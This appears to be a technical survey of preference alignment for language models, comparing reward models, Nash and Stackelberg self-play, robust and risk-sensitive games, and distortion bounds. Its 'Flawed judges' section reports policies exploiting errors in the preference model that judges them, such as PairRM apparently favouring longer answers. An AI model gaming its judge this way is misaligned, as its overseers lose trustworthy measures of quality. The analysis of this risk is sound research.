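A reward function captures a group's preferences in a weak sense if it always gives the higher score to the response that the majority prefers. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that if there are no ties, such a function exists exactly when the group's preferences contain no cycle. The Bradley–Terry model is harder to satisfy because its scores must also reproduce the size of each majority.

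If the shares of labelers who hold each of the six possible rankings of three responses are random, about 6% of the mixes produce a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses $n$ grows. They assume at least three labelers, each of whom strictly ranks all the responses, and they draw the rankings independently from the Luce model. This model gives response $i$ a weight $\lambda_i$ and fills the ranking from the top, choosing each next response from those left with probability proportional to its weight. If all the weights lie between two fixed positive bounds, the probability of at least one cycle is at least $1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ do not depend on $n$. They conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences.

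The assumptions do not support such a broad conclusion. In the Luce model, a random labeler prefers response $i$ to response $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$. This is the Bradley–Terry model with scores $\ln\lambda_i$, so one score per response reproduces the population's preferences exactly. The cycles arise because a small panel votes on more and more responses. For example, with three responses of weights 3, 2 and 1, a panel of three labelers produces a cycle 3.3% of the time, and the rate falls to zero as the panel grows. The panel's members do disagree, but another panel would have different cycles, so a developer who wants to serve the whole population should average the cycles out.

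A whole population can also have cyclic preferences, as in the three-rater example. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard as a real-world case. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026) cites several studies that observed cycles in human feedback. It is much less clear how often cycles occur when people compare a language model's responses.

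Better measurements exist for language models used as judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) took three models' answers to each AlpacaEval instruction and had a judge compare every pair in both orders. The table shows the percentage of instructions on which the judge's verdicts were intransitive.

| Differences in quality among the three models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
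|---|---|---|
| Large between best and middle, large between middle and worst | 4.0 | 21.4 |
| Large between best and middle, small between middle and worst | 6.0 | 22.5 |
| Small between best and middle, large between middle and worst | 4.0 | 22.9 |
| Small between both pairs | 8.5 | 20.9 |

Deciding three comparisons by coin flip would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were not much more consistent than chance. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of two answers reversed at least one of its preferences. GPT-4-Turbo's cycles were also more common where the order mattered, but some remained where it did not. Xu and colleagues attribute the remaining cycles to the judge's criteria, which may work like rock, paper, scissors when answers are similar in quality. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its sensitivity to order but increased the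 number of cycles.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers another explanation for cycles in a single model's choices. The model may follow different orderings on different occasions, each consistent, with a cycle appearing only when researchers pool the answers. The cycle would then reflect differences between the orderings rather than random error.

GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on 20 models contained no cycles when averaged over all the instructions. Xu and colleagues ranked the models by comparing every pair and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results, which raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's human-vote ranking from 95.0% to 96.4%. A single score per model therefore worked well when every pair was compared. This is good evidence that rewards can rank models, but weaker evidence about training, where the game is between responses to one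 prompt and cycles do not average out across prompts.

A developer can separate disagreement from noise by asking the same raters about the same pairs more than once. Cycles caused by random errors tend to disappear as judgments accumulate, while those caused by stable differences between raters persist. The difference matters for the choice of method, since self-play did worse than a reward model on some of Swamy and colleagues' tasks when the preferences were merely noisy.

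### Smith consistency

When no response beats all the others, the natural replacement for a single winner is the Smith set, the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside it. A method is Smith consistent if it gives only responses from this set.

Liu and colleagues proved that the equilibrium has this property when there are no ties. Suppose an equilibrium policy sometimes gave a response from outside the set. An opponent could sample from the same policy, redrawing until it got a response in the set. The opponent would win half the time against the policy's responses from the set and more than half the time against those from outside it. The policy would lose on average, which an equilibrium policy never does. If the policy gave only responses from outside the set, any member of the set would beat it.

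A reward maximizer can fail this test even without a cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two labelers rank three responses $y_1,y_2,y_3$ from best to worst, and three labelers rank them $y_3,y_1,y_2$. $y_3$ beats each of the others by three votes to two, so the equilibrium policy always gives it. But $y_1$ has a higher average win rate than $y_3$ (70% versus 60%), so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair ranks $y_1$ first.

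Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, asked which other payoffs would keep this guarantee. They replace the preference probability $t$ with a function $\Psi(t)$ that is continuous at ½. The game is Smith consistent exactly when

$$\Psi(t)+\Psi(1-t)=2\,\Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{ for all }t,\qquad \Psi(t)<\Psi(\tfrac12)\ \text{ for }t<\tfrac12.$$

The probability itself and its log-odds, $\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$, both meet these conditions. The guarantee therefore does not depend on the exact size of each majority, so it tolerates some errors in the preference model. The model must still identify the majority correctly for every pair, and its probabilities for the two orders of a pair must add up to one.

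Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use do not guarantee this sum, including the one that Munos and colleagues trained. Averaging the model's output over both orders fixes this but doubles the number of evaluations. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes an alternative, the General Preference Model, which can still represent cycles. Its score for a pair changes sign when the two responses are swapped, so the sum is always one.

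### Why preference matching fails

Smith consistency limits which responses a policy gives, but not how often it gives each one. A stricter standard, preference matching, asks for probabilities that reflect how people are divided. With Bradley–Terry scores $r$, the matching policy is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(y')}}.$$

If 51% of people prefer the first of two responses, this policy gives that response 51% of the time, while the equilibrium policy always gives it.

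Shi and colleagues prove that no practical choice of payoff makes the matching policy the unique equilibrium for every possible target. They require the payoff for two different responses to be a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities, since under Bradley–Terry comparisons provide information only about this ratio. The payoff when both players give the same response must be a constant, and neither the function nor the constant may depend on the number of possible responses $n$.

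A payoff that breaks the last rule shows what is missing. When the policy gives response $i$ and the opponent gives response $j$, let the payoff be $-\pi^*_j/\pi^*_i$, plus $n$ if the two responses are the same. If the policy is $\pi^*$, an opponent who always gives $j$ produces an average payoff of

$$-n\pi^*_j+n\pi^*_j=0.$$

This holds for every $j$, so the opponent has no reason to change. But the designer would need to know $n$, which is unknown and extremely large for text.

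The theorem covers only games without an entropy or KL term. If Bradley–Terry holds, the log-odds payoff equals $r(y)-r(y')$, so each player's best policy doesn't depend on the other's. Adding an entropy bonus of weight 1 then reduces the game to maximizing reward plus entropy, which gives exactly the matching policy. A game therefore has no advantage over a reward model if the goal is matching. Matching is also not always desirable. For example, on a factual question where 12% of raters pick the wrong answer, a matching policy would be wrong 12% of the time.

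### Distortion

A policy that wins most comparisons may still leave people worse off on average. Suppose each of the five labelers from the earlier example values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.9 and their last at 0. The equilibrium's choice, $y_3$, then has an average value of 0.60, while the reward model's choice, $y_1$, has 0.94. A majority vote doesn't measure how strongly labelers hold their preferences, and here three prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$ only slightly, while the other two strongly prefer $y_1$.

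*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how large such losses can be. Each user $u$ assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1, and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably users choose the response they value more. Users make fewer errors when their preferences are stronger, so their error rates give some information about preference strength. With $\beta=5$, the five labelers would prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$ only 38% of the time, and both methods would choose $y_1$.

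A method's distortion is the largest possible ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of the policy it produces. A distortion of 2 means that the policy may deliver only half of what was possible. For Nash learning, it is exactly

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is 2.5 for $\beta=5$ and 5.0 for $\beta=10$.

The proof of the upper bound replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. If $U$ is the average utility of a policy, then for any two policies

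$$\mathcal P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tfrac12\le\beta\big(L\,U(\pi)-\ell\,U(\pi')\big),\qquad L=\tfrac14,\quad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}{\beta}.$$

Let $\pi$ be the equilibrium policy and $\pi'$ the policy with the highest average utility. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time, so the left-hand side is not negative. Therefore $U(\pi')/U(\pi)\le L/\ell$, which is the formula above. The argument also works when both policies must stay within a given KL divergence of the reference.

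No method can do better if each user supplies a single comparison. With $\beta=5$, suppose 20% of users value response $a$ at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value $a$ at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Each response in any pair then wins about 50% of the comparisons. The average utility of $a$ is 0.20 and that of any other response is 0.08, but the data don't distinguish $a$ from the others.

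Reward-based training has a higher worst-case distortion than Nash learning. Without a KL limit, it is between about $\beta$ and $\beta^2/4$ for large $\beta$, compared with $\beta/2$. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially in $\beta$ if the responses that raters compare differ from those the reference policy generates.

For example, suppose there are three responses and $\beta=10$. Nearly everyone values $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.1 and $b$ at 0, while 0.03% of users value only $b$. Suppose also that $c$ appears in the comparisons about 22,000 times as often as $a$ or $b$. Almost all the data on $a$ and $b$ then come from comparisons with $c$, which both almost always lose. Because a few users value only $b$, it loses slightly less often than $a$, so the reward model ranks it higher. If the reference policy almost never writes $c$, the KL limit effectively restricts the trained policy to $a$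 and $b$. The reward-trained policy picks $b$, whose average utility is about 330 times lower than that of $a$. Nash learning picks $a$, which beats $b$ 73% of the time.

This advantage depends on knowing the result of $a$ against $b$, a pair that would occur once in about 240 million comparisons. A preference model would have to infer the result from other prompts. Gölz and colleagues also leave open whether the exponential loss can occur when the compared responses come from the reference policy, which is often roughly the case. The bounds are a good argument that Nash learning is safer in the worst case, but they do not show that it gives higher average utility in typical cases.

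### Minorities and variety

Liu and colleagues argue that Nash learning preserves minority preferences, because the equilibrium policy mixes several responses whenever no response beats all the others. Under the Luce model, the probability that a panel of three labelers has a response that beats all the others falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. This argument has the same weakness as their result on cycles, because the mixing disappears if the panel is large enough to reflect the population's Bradley–Terry preferences, which always have a winner unless the top scores tie.

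Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, reach a less favorable conclusion. They let a model offer $k$ responses from which each user picks a favorite. If 51% of users prefer A and 49% prefer B, the equilibrium policy offers $k$ copies of A, and the 49% still prefer B. Two samples from an even mixture of A and B would satisfy at least 87% of users against either response, counting ties as wins.

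Their alternative is a game with $k+1$ players, in which a player wins if the user prefers its response to all the others. At a symmetric equilibrium, each player wins with probability $1/(k+1)$, and no other policy could win more often against $k$ equilibrium players. So $k$ samples from the equilibrium policy win against any single response at least $k/(k+1)$ of the time, which is 67% for two samples and 90% for nine. No method can guarantee more in general. Cai and Zheng prove convergence results for self-play in this game. The guarantee is useful only if users will read several answers or another model can choose for them.

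### A leader and a follower

Pásztor and colleagues let the players move in sequence. The Leader gives a response $y$, and the Follower sees it and tries to give a better one. Leaving out the KL penalties, the Leader's policy $\pi$ and the Follower's policy $\omega$ solve

$$\max_\pi\min_\omega\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,\mathbb E_{y'\sim\omega(\cdot\mid x,y)}\big[\mathcal P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big].$$

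The solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium. The Leader gains nothing by randomizing, because the Follower sees the actual response before answering.

Suppose 40% of raters rank three responses $ABC$, 35% rank them $BCA$ and 25% rank them $CAB$. Then A beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The ordinary equilibrium gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The Leader always gives A, because its worst defeat is the narrowest, and the Follower answers with C. If the Follower then receives its own response as input, it gives B. These three responses include every rater's favorite, while three independent draws from the ordinary equilibrium would do so only 18% of the time. However, the Leader alone wins only 40% of comparisons against its best opponent, while the ordinary equilibrium policy wins 50%.

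Both players train by gradient steps, on different timescales. Pásztor and colleagues tested models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The Leader performed about as well as a policy from Nash learning, and the Follower consistently beat policies from both Nash learning and reward-based training. The Follower also improved answers from other models without further training. Each Follower answer requires a draft first, so some of the Follower's lead may come from the extra computation.

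### Uncertain preferences and risk

An equilibrium can rest on a narrow majority that the data barely support. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, call this problem fragile consensus. Their game lets the adversary choose both the opposing policy $\nu$ and the preference function $p$:

$$\max_\pi\min_\nu\min_{p:\,D(p\,\|\,\hat p)\le\rho}J(\pi,\nu;p).$$

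Here $J$ is the win rate with KL penalties of strength $\tau$, $\hat p$ is the estimated preference function, and $D$ is the sum of the KL divergences over all pairs. The adversary can turn a 52% majority into a 49% minority with $\rho=0.002$, but it needs $\rho=0.24$ to do the same to an 80% majority. The policy therefore learns to rely on large majorities.

The exact problem is computationally hard, because the best choice of opponent depends on the preference function and vice versa. Ahmed and colleagues solve an approximation with four players: the policy, its opponent, the preference function and a variable that sets the penalty for departing from $\hat p$. The average strategies converge at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. The approximate value is never higher than the true worst-case value, but by their analysis it can be lower by as much as $\rho/(4\tau)$, which is 0.05 for $\rho=0.002$ and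 $\tau=0.01$.

In small artificial games, the robust policy had a better worst case than Nash-MD on every prompt. On summaries, outside language-model judges preferred it in five of six configurations. Ahmed and colleagues say these experiments illustrate the method and do not verify its guarantee.

An average win rate can also conceal bad outcomes. Suppose one response wins 60% of the time against every opposing response, while another always beats 60% of them and always loses to the rest. Both win 60% on average, but the first still wins 60% of the time against the opponents that always beat the second. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with a convex risk measure, which can give more weight to such bad outcomes.

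Horwitz and colleagues show that self-play is still justified with the risk measures they use, even though these are nonlinear and the two players' payoffs no longer add up to a constant. With these measures, adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the risk value. One player's chance of winning is 1 minus the other's, so both players face the same problem up to a constant, and a single policy can play both sides. If the KL penalty is strong enough relative to the sensitivity to risk, the last policy converges linearly with exact updates.

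Estimation is harder because a small sample often misses rare bad outcomes, which makes a response look safer than it is. The researchers add a second learner that tracks and corrects this bias. In their experiments, this improved safety win rates, including on categories of harm withheld from training, with no statistically significant drop in preference win rate. The version they focus on measures risk across the opponent's responses. A response that offends a small group of users can still look safe if the preference function has already averaged over users, so protecting such groups requires applying the risk measure across annotators as well.

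### Several criteria at once

A judge who combines helpfulness and safety into one verdict has already decided how to trade them off. An alternative is to keep a separate preference function for each criterion and make the payoff a vector. In 1956, David Blackwell identified the conditions under which a player can force the average of such a vector toward a chosen target set, whatever the opponent does. In 2020, Kush Bhatia and colleagues used this idea to extend the minimax winner to several criteria. The designer specifies a set of acceptable win rates, and the policy minimizes its greatest possible distance from that set.

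The designer may have to accept a win rate below 50% on each criterion. Suppose A always beats B on helpfulness and B always beats A on safety. If a tie counts as half a win, an even mixture of the two wins 25% of the time against A on helpfulness and 25% of the time against B on safety. No other policy guarantees at least 25% on both. A combined judge that weights the criteria equally would score A and B the same, so any mixture would be acceptable. In a user study on autonomous driving, Bhatia and colleagues found that people preferred the multi-criteria solution overall to the ordinary minimax winner.

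### Flawed judges and the cost of comparisons

Replacing a reward model with a preference model does not stop a policy from exploiting errors in the model that judges its responses. If the preference model wrongly prefers some worthless response to every other response, then without a KL penalty the equilibrium policy outputs only that response. In the SPPO experiments, PairRM apparently favored the IPO-trained model's answers because they were longer.

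One reply is that win rates are bounded, so a KL penalty limits the damage. A reward model can do worse, because its mistaken scores have no upper limit. But the protection fades quickly as the penalty weakens. In the regularized game, if the judge prefers a response to every ordinary response 60% of the time, its probability relative to theirs rises by a factor of $e^{0.1/\tau}$. Suppose the reference policy writes it once in a million responses. At equilibrium its probability is 2% for $\tau=0.01$ and 21% for $\tau=0.008$, the value that Munos and colleagues used, but 99.8% for $\tau=0.005$. The penalty also holds the policy back from rare responses that are good.

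The robust game is a more direct reply, but its adversary can choose only preference functions near the estimated one, so it guards better against small errors on many pairs than against a large error about one unusual response. Collecting fresh judgments on the policy's current output can reveal such errors, and reward-based training can do the same.

Comparisons also require more judge calls than scores, and showing the judge both orders of each pair doubles the number. But training rarely needs every pair, as INPO's knockout tournament and SPPO's runs with only two sampled responses showed. In evaluation, Xu and colleagues' method adds a model to a ranking of 20 with five matches instead of 19 by picking opponents close to the model's estimated level, and the results agree with human rankings nearly as well. After training, the policy needs no judge unless it uses a method that compares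 several responses for each prompt.
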